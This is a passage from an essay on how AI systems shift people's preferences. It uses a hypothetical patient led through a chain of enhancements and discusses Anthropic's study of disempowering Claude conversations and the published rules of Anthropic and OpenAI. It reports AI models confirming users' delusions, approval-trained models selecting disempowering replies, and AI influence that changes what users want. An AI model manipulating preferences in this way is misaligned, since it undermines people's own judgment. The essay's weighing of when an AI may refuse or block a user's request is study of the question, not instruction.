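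Carroll and colleagues deliberately define influence broadly enough to cover accidents like this. Some earlier researchers had counted only cases in which the AI gains from changing the person's preferences, and hoped that accidental effects would be less harmful. In this example the AI gains from the change, although its designers never meant it to. An AI might also change people without gaining anything, for instance by suggesting procedures in alphabetical order.

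Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give another reason why a system can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. What people do shapes what they like, so a system built to change behaviour will tend to change preferences as a side effect. The new preferences lead to more of the same behaviour, and the system then learns from that. Companies often defend their systems by saying that they only affect what people do and leave them free to choose, but this overlooks the effect on preferences.

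Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. Whether a change is permissible depends partly on a person's *meta-preferences*, or preferences about what to prefer, and partly on their *preference-change preferences*, or preferences about how their preferences should form. A man might want to enjoy exercise, for example, but not want to be hypnotised into it. Franklin and colleagues list several warning signs of manipulation but offer no single test for it. A method may bypass a person's capacity to reflect, serve someone else's interests, or leave the person unable to understand why they now want what they want.

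The last of these applies to Ana even if the clinic never lies. If someone asked her why she accepted the endpoint, she would say that it no longer frightened her. She wouldn't know that the AI had offered her the calmer temperament first because of how it would affect her next answer. If the clinic told her, she would understand why she changed her mind, but the result would still conflict with her first self's meta-preferences.

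Deliberate influence can also be permissible. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. If the AI did this with accurate evidence that people could weigh for themselves, it respected their ability to reflect, even though its designers intended it to change their minds.

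### Evidence from real conversations

The best recent evidence on how an AI affects people's judgment in everyday use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would give someone false beliefs, lead them to value judgments that were not really theirs, or have them act against their own values. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. One model filtered out those with negligible risk, such as ordinary coding help, and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of the second model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is not a very demanding standard with only four levels.

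The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message or acting on a false belief.

| Type of distortion | What a severe case looks like | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
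| Actions | The user hands over many decisions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases were therefore rare, though Anthropic points out that even a low rate affects many people because so many use AI. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those about software. Decisions about enhancement are presumably more like those about relationships and lifestyle.

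Sharma and colleagues then examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote for them, and regretted it at once, saying "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition." The method partly explains the lower ratings, because the researchers used expressions of regret to identify these cases. People who had come to believe something false and acted on it still gave higher ratings than average. Most of them, like Paul and Healy's students who are content to be vampires, showed no regret.

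Training an AI on such ratings might teach it to do more of what people later regret. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a system that predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated up to 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose the best. The share of disempowering replies among those chosen didn't change much when the model had more replies to choose from. At least for this model, training on approval doesn't seem to push strongly towards disempowerment, but it doesn't reliably prevent it either.

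Unlike in the clinic's search, users generally led these conversations by asking for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?", and Claude went along. The conversations that distorted beliefs most resemble a chain. In most groups of these, users made a claim, Claude confirmed it, and the users then made a larger claim based on it. Conversations about value judgments and actions more often stayed at the same level. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Claude or its users might have changed, or different people might have started leaving ratings.

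None of this shows that an AI could lead someone to an enhancement they had refused. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user had rejected something and later drifted into it. They had no record of what people valued beforehand and no comparison group who hadn't used Claude. Claude also influenced these users only through words, whereas Ana's procedures change the mind she would use to reconsider them. To find a chain like hers, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, starting from a written record of what they refused. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviews and studies across several conversations because they expect small distortions to build up over time.

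## Rules an AI could follow, and whether any should block a chain

An AI that worked with Ana for months could notice that she is well on her way to a condition she once refused, which a study of single conversations would miss. The AI might *offer* her the next procedure, *supply* one she has asked for, *warn* her where the procedures are leading, or *block* her from getting one.

These acts interfere with Ana to very different degrees. An AI that stops making offers takes nothing away from her, because she can still ask. This may end the chain anyway, since so far she has only said yes to offers and may not want a seventh procedure enough to request it. A warning takes a few minutes of her time. Refusing to supply a procedure interferes more, though she can go to another clinic. Blocking a procedure means preventing her from getting it anywhere, so if only one clinic in the world sells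 it, that clinic's refusal has the same effect. People who think it would be outrageous to stop a competent woman from enhancing herself can still object to an AI that suggests it to her every fortnight.

The table shows how far Ana would get under seven kinds of rule, with two versions of the rule that caps change. The limits are examples, and she could choose others. As before, she will accept a condition if it keeps at least half of the attachment she has at that moment.

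| Rule | Steps Ana takes | Attachment left | Ability (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honour each consent as she gives it | 25 | 7% | 10.8 |
| Forecast the chain, then ask again | 4 if she plans ahead, 25 if she ignores the forecast | 66% or 7% | 1.5 or 10.8 |
| First-self veto on anything below 80% | 2 | 81% | 1.2 |
| Cap on the speed of change | 25, but later | 7% | 10.8 |
| Cap on total change, with a floor of 50% | 6 | 53% | 1.8 |
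| Three steps, then the changed Ana may raise the limit | 3 if she leaves it alone, 25 if she keeps raising it | 73% or 7% | 1.3 or 10.8 |
| A fence that Ana sets at six steps | 6 | 53% | 1.8 |
| Reversible steps with regular reviews | Anything up to 25, depending on the review | At least 7% | Up to 10.8 |

### Honouring each consent, or forecasting the chain

An AI that honours each consent needs to know only that Ana is competent, informed and free to refuse. It never overrides her, and it gives nobody any power over her. But it also ignores her original refusal, so she reaches the endpoint she refused. The rule doesn't require the AI to offer procedures, so it could supply everything Ana asked for and never raise the subject again after she had turned the endpoint down.

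A forecast requires the AI to know much more. Before the first step, it would tell Ana how many steps the clinic plans, what they would do to her and how she is likely to answer, then ask whether she still wants to begin. If it told her she would take all 25, she might refuse the first, and the forecast would be false because she had heard it. An accurate forecast has to allow for her reaction, as "You will stop after four" does. If Ana believes it, she can safely begin, and after four steps she can see that a fifth would lead her to the eleventh, which is further than she is willing to go.

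The forecast fails if the clinic adds to the list afterwards, or if Ana doesn't believe it. She may well doubt it, because people tend to expect less change in themselves than older people report having gone through. Repeating the warning later would do less good. At step ten Ana would have only 35% of her attachment left, and she might see the loss as progress. The AI should therefore give the full forecast before the first step, while she still minds the loss.

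### A veto for the first self

Under a first-self veto, Ana names the conditions she rejects and the AI refuses any step that would take her into one. If she rejects anything below 80% of her original attachment, she can take two steps, which leave her with 81%, but not a third, which would leave her with 73%. The AI needs a reliable way to measure her attachment. If it underestimated the result of the second step by two points, it would refuse a step she accepts.

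In a comment on Armstrong's essay, nigerweiss described a stricter veto for an AI that is working out someone's extrapolated volition. Before the AI changes its picture of the person's values, it should predict all the further changes that would follow. If the person wouldn't find the result palatable, it shouldn't make even the first change. For Ana, this veto would forbid the first step whenever the AI expects her to take all 25. But an AI that controls the supply can expect to refuse the third step, in which case the first two don't lead to anything she objects to. The stricter veto makes more sense for an adviser that can't refuse her later steps.

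nigerweiss wrote that such an AI would never give people values they find objectionable "right now", and for Ana a lot depends on what date that is. If it means the day she refused, she takes two steps. Suppose instead that the AI asks her again at every step, and each time she rejects anything below 80% of her *current* attachment. If the AI considers only the next step, she will take all 25, because each one leaves her with 90% of what she had. If it looks ahead to the end of the list, it will let her take just one. At step 22 the remaining three would leave her with 73% of what she then had, so she would stop there, and the same reasoning gives stopping points at 19, 16 and so on down to 1.

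In the same comment, nigerweiss pointed out the veto's great weakness. Profoundly racist people would never accept a non-racist version of their values, even if it came from knowing more and thinking more clearly, and nigerweiss expected the same of the devoutly religious. At 25, Ben would certainly have vetoed becoming the person he is at 55.

### Capping the speed or the total

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how much an AI may change a person, whatever the person thinks of the change. Written a little more simply, they are:

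```
Δ(t) = d( E[θ(t)] with the AI,  E[θ(t)] under a baseline )

Δ(t) ≤ δ_max                          at every time t
J = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B        over the whole period
```

Here θ(*t*) is the person's preferences at time *t*, E is the average over what might happen, and *d* is some measure of distance. The baseline is what the AI's influence should be compared with, such as leaving the person alone. In Ana's case, the distance can be the share of her attachment she has lost, and the baseline is an Ana who never has a procedure and keeps all of it. After *n* steps, the distance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

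The paper presents δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far Ana can get from the baseline, not how far she can move in each step. If δ_max is 0.5, she can take six steps, which together reduce her attachment by 47%, but not a seventh, which would bring the loss to 52%.

A true speed limit, which compares each condition with the one before, wouldn't protect her. None of her steps removes more than ten points of her original attachment, so a limit of ten points a month would never stop her. With a limit of one step a year, she would still reach the same endpoint after 25 years. The delay would give her family more time to influence her, but she would become less and less attached to them during that time.

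The total, *J*, behaves oddly for a different reason. It adds up Ana's distance from the baseline at every moment, so a change counts for more the longer it lasts. Suppose she takes one step a month for six months and then stops for good. Her total is about 1.8 when she stops, and it keeps rising by 0.47 a month. If the budget *B* is 5, she exceeds it in the thirteenth month, seven months after her last procedure. To keep her within the budget, the AI would have to undo some steps or allow fewer to begin with. Yet without the other limit, the same budget would let her spend five months at the endpoint if she moved straight there and straight back. That may be sensible if the main worry is permanence, but most people wouldn't expect a limit on total change to work this way.

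Applying the limit to expected loss creates another loophole. Suppose an AI took one patient in ten, chosen by lot, all the way to the endpoint and left the rest alone. Each patient's expected loss would be about nine points, well within a limit of 50, but one in ten would be left with 7% of their attachment. Anyone who uses these formulas for a case like Ana's should apply the limit to each person's actual loss.

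Someone also has to choose the baseline. *Constructive Alignment* suggests that the right comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor. The clinic could likewise compare its AI with its human staff, and if they would have sold Ana all 25 steps, the AI's measured influence on her would be zero. The paper also concedes that leaving people alone is a poor baseline when their existing values involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A cap measured from young Ben's prejudice would restrict an AI that helped him lose it. Someone therefore has to decide whose values are good enough to protect before applying the cap.

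The paper's other constraints do little to help Ana, and one might even push her further along the chain. That constraint limits conflict between the layers of a person's preferences. Ana starts with such a conflict, because she wants more ability and also wants to stay someone who loves her family. The procedures settle it by weakening one of these desires. Once she is partway through the chain, finishing it could be the quickest way to reduce the conflict that remains.

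### Letting the changed self raise the limit

nigerweiss proposed a compromise between the veto and no limit at all. The AI would allow only a small number of changes between a person and their extrapolated values, "like two or three", so that drift couldn't take them anywhere horrifying but they weren't stuck for ever. If the extrapolated person approved, the number could go up or down later.

The proposal limits the number of changes but not their size. In Armstrong's sequence, the third change extends equal concern to every sentient creature and the fourth extends it to every living thing. A limit of three would stop him before the fourth, which many people would find alarming, but in another sequence the alarming change could come second. The clinic could also stay within the limit by making each procedure bigger. Three steps that each multiplied Ana's ability by 2.2 and cut her attachment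 to 42% of its previous level would take her to the endpoint she refused.

Even with small steps, the chain may start again when Ana reaches the limit. After three steps she has 73% of her attachment, and three more would leave her with 73% of that, a further loss well within what she will tolerate. If she may raise the limit by three steps each time she reaches it, she can complete the chain by raising it only eight times.

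Still, a limit that has moved once doesn't always keep moving. Alexander notes in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* that parts of Europe have banned Holocaust denial for years and people there seem content with the ban. He suggests that tradition now protects this exception to free speech, making it a new stopping point. But a country that bans one opinion keeps most of its reasons for allowing the others, whereas Ana loses some of her reasons for refusing at every step. She also has no tradition to protect her limit. The compromise would suit her better if raising the limit required something the steps hadn't changed, such as the agreement of a person she had named at the start.

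### A fence that Ana sets herself

Ana could instead decide at the outset to stop after six steps, and tell the AI to refuse her a seventh. The AI would then have the same role as the friend who holds Gandhi's possessions. It would only have to count her steps and remember her instruction, without measuring her attachment, predicting her choices or judging whether the endpoint was good for her.

The difficulty comes when she asks it to forget. Psychiatry has an agreement for this situation called the *Ulysses contract*, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could safely listen to the Sirens. A woman with bipolar disorder might write while she is well that doctors should treat her during her next manic episode even if she objects. Dutch law provides for such agreements. In a 2021 British survey by Gergel and colleagues, 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder favoured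 them, and most of those in favour said that illness distorts their thinking.

There is better evidence on joint crisis plans, a weaker kind of agreement in which patients and staff write down what should happen in a crisis without making it binding. In a trial by Henderson and colleagues (2004), 13% of patients with a plan were compulsorily admitted or treated, compared with 27% of those without one. In a larger trial by Thornicroft and colleagues (2013), the figures were 18% and 20%, which is no real difference. Writing down what you want evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it later. An AI that controlled the supply could at least keep the document and make time to read it.

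But the psychiatric contract gets most of its authority from two facts that don't hold for Ana. The patient can't make competent decisions during the episode, and she will normally recover and judge the treatment by the values she had when she signed. After six steps Ana is competent, and if she stays where she is, she won't regain the values she had when she signed. Patients have also usually had earlier episodes and know what they are guarding against, while Ana had to choose her limit before taking any step. The survey therefore supports her limit only in part. It shows that people can reasonably want to be held to an earlier decision, but not that they would want this when their later judgment was sound.

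A waiting period would soften the fence and filter out impulses, but it wouldn't do much about drift. If Ana asked for a seventh step and the AI made her wait six months and then ask again, she would probably still want it, because waiting doesn't restore her attachment. A better condition for release would restore what the steps removed. The clinic could temporarily reverse the procedures and let her decide with her full attachment, as the Dutch patient decided with his stimulator off.

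### Steps she can undo

The last kind of rule allows only procedures that Ana can reverse, and has the AI stop periodically to review how things are going. *Constructive Alignment* offers a reason for this, which is that an AI unsure of what someone wants should keep their options open instead of committing them to its best guess. Researchers often measure how open a person's options are, which they call *empowerment*, by how strongly the person's actions affect the futures they can reach. By that measure alone, the endpoint would look excellent, because a mind ten times as capable could reach futures that Ana can't. The paper avoids this conclusion by asking the AI to also protect flexibility in what people value and believe, and Ana would have less of that flexibility at the endpoint.

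Reversibility alone won't stop the chain, because at step 25 Ana could go back but wouldn't want to. A review that asks whether she is happy won't stop it either, since she will say yes every time. If the AI instead checks her life against standards she wrote down beforehand, she will stop when she fails to meet them, provided that the AI treats failure as a reason to stop and not as a topic for discussion. Another of Armstrong's commenters, moridinamael, wanted each new version of a person to argue its case to the original, who would remain in existence throughout as the basis for comparison. An AI could do that with models of people, but for Ana herself a written record is usually the closest available substitute.

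A stricter scheme would make every procedure wear off after a year unless she renewed it. Once a year she would return to full attachment, remember what the enhanced life was like, and choose again. If she renewed everything, it would be hard to attribute the result to drift. But the scheme would be expensive, and if she had taken a job that needed her extra ability, she might renew to keep her salary, which would make the annual choice less free than it looked.

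### The case against blocking

On the day the AI refuses her seventh step, Ana is 77% more capable than the earlier Ana who set the limit. She knows what six steps are like, which the earlier Ana knew nothing about. She is threatening nobody, and no doctor would call her incompetent. If her mother had forbidden the procedure in an old letter, hardly anyone would expect Ana to obey, and it isn't obvious why a letter Ana wrote herself should have more authority. Davies argues that a value counts because of how much it matters to the person who holds it, and that reasoning applies to the later Ana's values too.

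The charge of paternalism succeeds against any veto that Ana never asked for. She refused the endpoint, but refusing a drink is different from asking the barman not to serve you later in the evening. If she did ask for the veto, the AI isn't replacing her idea of her own good with its own. She still may not be bound by it, since people can normally cancel their own instructions. The strongest argument for the veto is that wrongly supplying a step may be harder to correct than wrongly refusing it. If the AI wrongly refuses, Ana loses nothing she already had and can have the step next year, but if it wrongly supplies the step, she may no longer want to undo it. This is a good argument for delay and for a refusal that someone can lift, but not for a permanent ban. It is weaker if Ana is 80 years old or needs the extra ability soon.

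A related objection is that blocking would keep people immature. Vratko_Polak, replying to nigerweiss, imagined children who realise that as adults they will care more about work and less about play. They don't want this, so they call it the "problem of growing up" and look for a safe solution. A guard who took their side would do them great harm. The commenter CAE_Jones answered that more work and less play isn't clearly a better set of values, and that many adults work mainly so they can keep enjoying what they enjoyed as children. Both may be right, since children are poor judges of adulthood and some of what adults call maturity is only a response to needing to earn a living.

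The objection is strongest against an AI that protects a person's old values from every influence. It is weaker against one that only withholds a particular procedure, because the ordinary causes of change remain. Ana can still read, argue, have children and lose interest in her books for reasons of her own, and Ben would still have his thirty years at work. But if some things are worth caring about and only a much larger mind can appreciate them, withholding the procedure will keep Ana from ever finding out, and no unenhanced person can tell her whether she is missing anything.

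Forecasting errors are a more practical worry, because a forecast can be accurate enough to justify a warning but nowhere near accurate enough to justify a block. Suppose 1,000 people begin a series of enhancements, and 100 of them would end up in a condition they had refused. An AI correctly flags 90 of these people, but also wrongly flags 90 of the other 900. (These figures are invented, and the assumed accuracy is generous.) Half of the people it flags would have stopped sensibly by themselves. A warning would give those 90 people a conversation they didn't need, while a block would deprive them of something that would have been good for them.

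NancyLebovitz, in the same discussion of Armstrong's essay, doubted that such forecasts could ever be very good, because people get many of their values from experience, which limits how far anyone can extrapolate to experiences a person hasn't had. NancyLebovitz compared the forecasts to business plans, which are of limited use because a company discovers new opportunities by doing the work. A fence avoids most of this problem, because the AI only has to count. Ana's own forecast could still be wrong, and six steps could turn out to be too many or too few.

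The last objection concerns who controls the guard. An AI that can block Ana's chain can block other people's, so a company that set the rules for a widely used AI would be deciding which changes millions of people may make to themselves. If it set the threshold wrong, the mistake would affect all of them at once. Others might put the guard to worse uses. For example, a religious community could have its members declare at 18 that they reject any future without their faith, and then ask the AI to block whatever might lead them to lose it. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gives a related reason for not training its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society. It says this would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

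Limits on the guard reduce this danger but don't remove it. Ana could choose who runs it, and shouldn't choose the clinic, which earns money from each step. Its authority could cover only the procedures she had named and expire on a date she had set, and she could appeal its decisions to a person. These limits work because Ana grants the authority, so they don't justify a general veto that a company or government applies to everyone. They also get harder to maintain as she changes. If she became ten times as clever as she was when she appointed the guard, it would need to be very hard to persuade or very powerful to hold out against her, which is another reason to block the chain early.

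These objections leave little room for blocking in the full sense. They leave some room for an AI that declines to supply a step because Ana told it to decline, and much more for one that stops making offers after a refusal and warns her properly before she starts.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two leading AI companies have published documents that bear on what their models would do if Ana asked for the seventh step. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. Claude should respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a programming bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then do what the user wants. It should also give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user", without being paternalistic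 or dishonest.

For Ana, this means a warning followed by the procedure. Claude couldn't treat refusal as the safe choice either, because under the constitution unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'". The constitution also allows the kinds of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, so someone who wants working code needn't sit through a programming lesson. That standard works well when reflection gives one answer, but Ana's answer would change along the chain. At the start she would not endorse relying on an AI that led her to the endpoint, but by the end she would.

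OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the five values in the new version is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is a reason not to encourage them to rely on an AI to make their decisions.

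The revised Spec also covers requests that a person might later reconsider, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to the Spec, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines that person's agency. The model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think, and it can raise these points, for instance when someone is about to send an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

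Under that last clause, the clinic's AI couldn't take Ana to the endpoint on the grounds that she will approve of it once she is there. It also couldn't refuse her the next step merely because it predicts that she would reject the endpoint if she thought harder. In effect, the Spec forbids a model to act on extrapolated volition without asking, but encourages it to help people do some of the extrapolating themselves.

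But the angry email is an easy case. The sender will probably regret it by morning, so the present and future selves disagree only briefly, and a reminder is usually enough. Ana's case is harder because her future self won't regret anything. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. Anthropic's programming bug example has the same limitation, because fixing a bug doesn't change what the programmer wants from the program.

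The two documents differ more in method than in what they would do for Ana. OpenAI relies mainly on principles and a chain of command, which determines whose instructions prevail. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they list some situations in which firm rules are better, including when "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". A fence is one of these situations. If the AI would reconsider whenever Ana produced a good enough argument, she would have a strong incentive to produce one, and after six steps she would be better at it than when she set the limit.

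Under either approach, it's unclear whether a fence would hold if Ana set it as an ordinary user. If she says "never give me a seventh step" and later says "I've changed my mind", both instructions come from the same account with the same standing, and an AI that respects a user's decisions will tend to follow the more recent one. The fence would be more secure if it came from the business that had set up the AI. OpenAI lets developers direct an application within the company's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the developer's. Anthropic similarly tells Claude to respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. Mowshowitz also reports a note in the revised Spec that a model shouldn't get round a restriction by delegating the forbidden task, so an assistant under such a fence couldn't have another AI book the procedure for her.

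In Ana's case, though, the clinic set up the AI. The clinic could add her limit to the AI's instructions, then remove it when she asked for the seventh step and offered to pay. She would do better to have an organisation that sells no procedures keep the limit, and to have the clinic agree before the first step to supply nothing without that organisation's consent.
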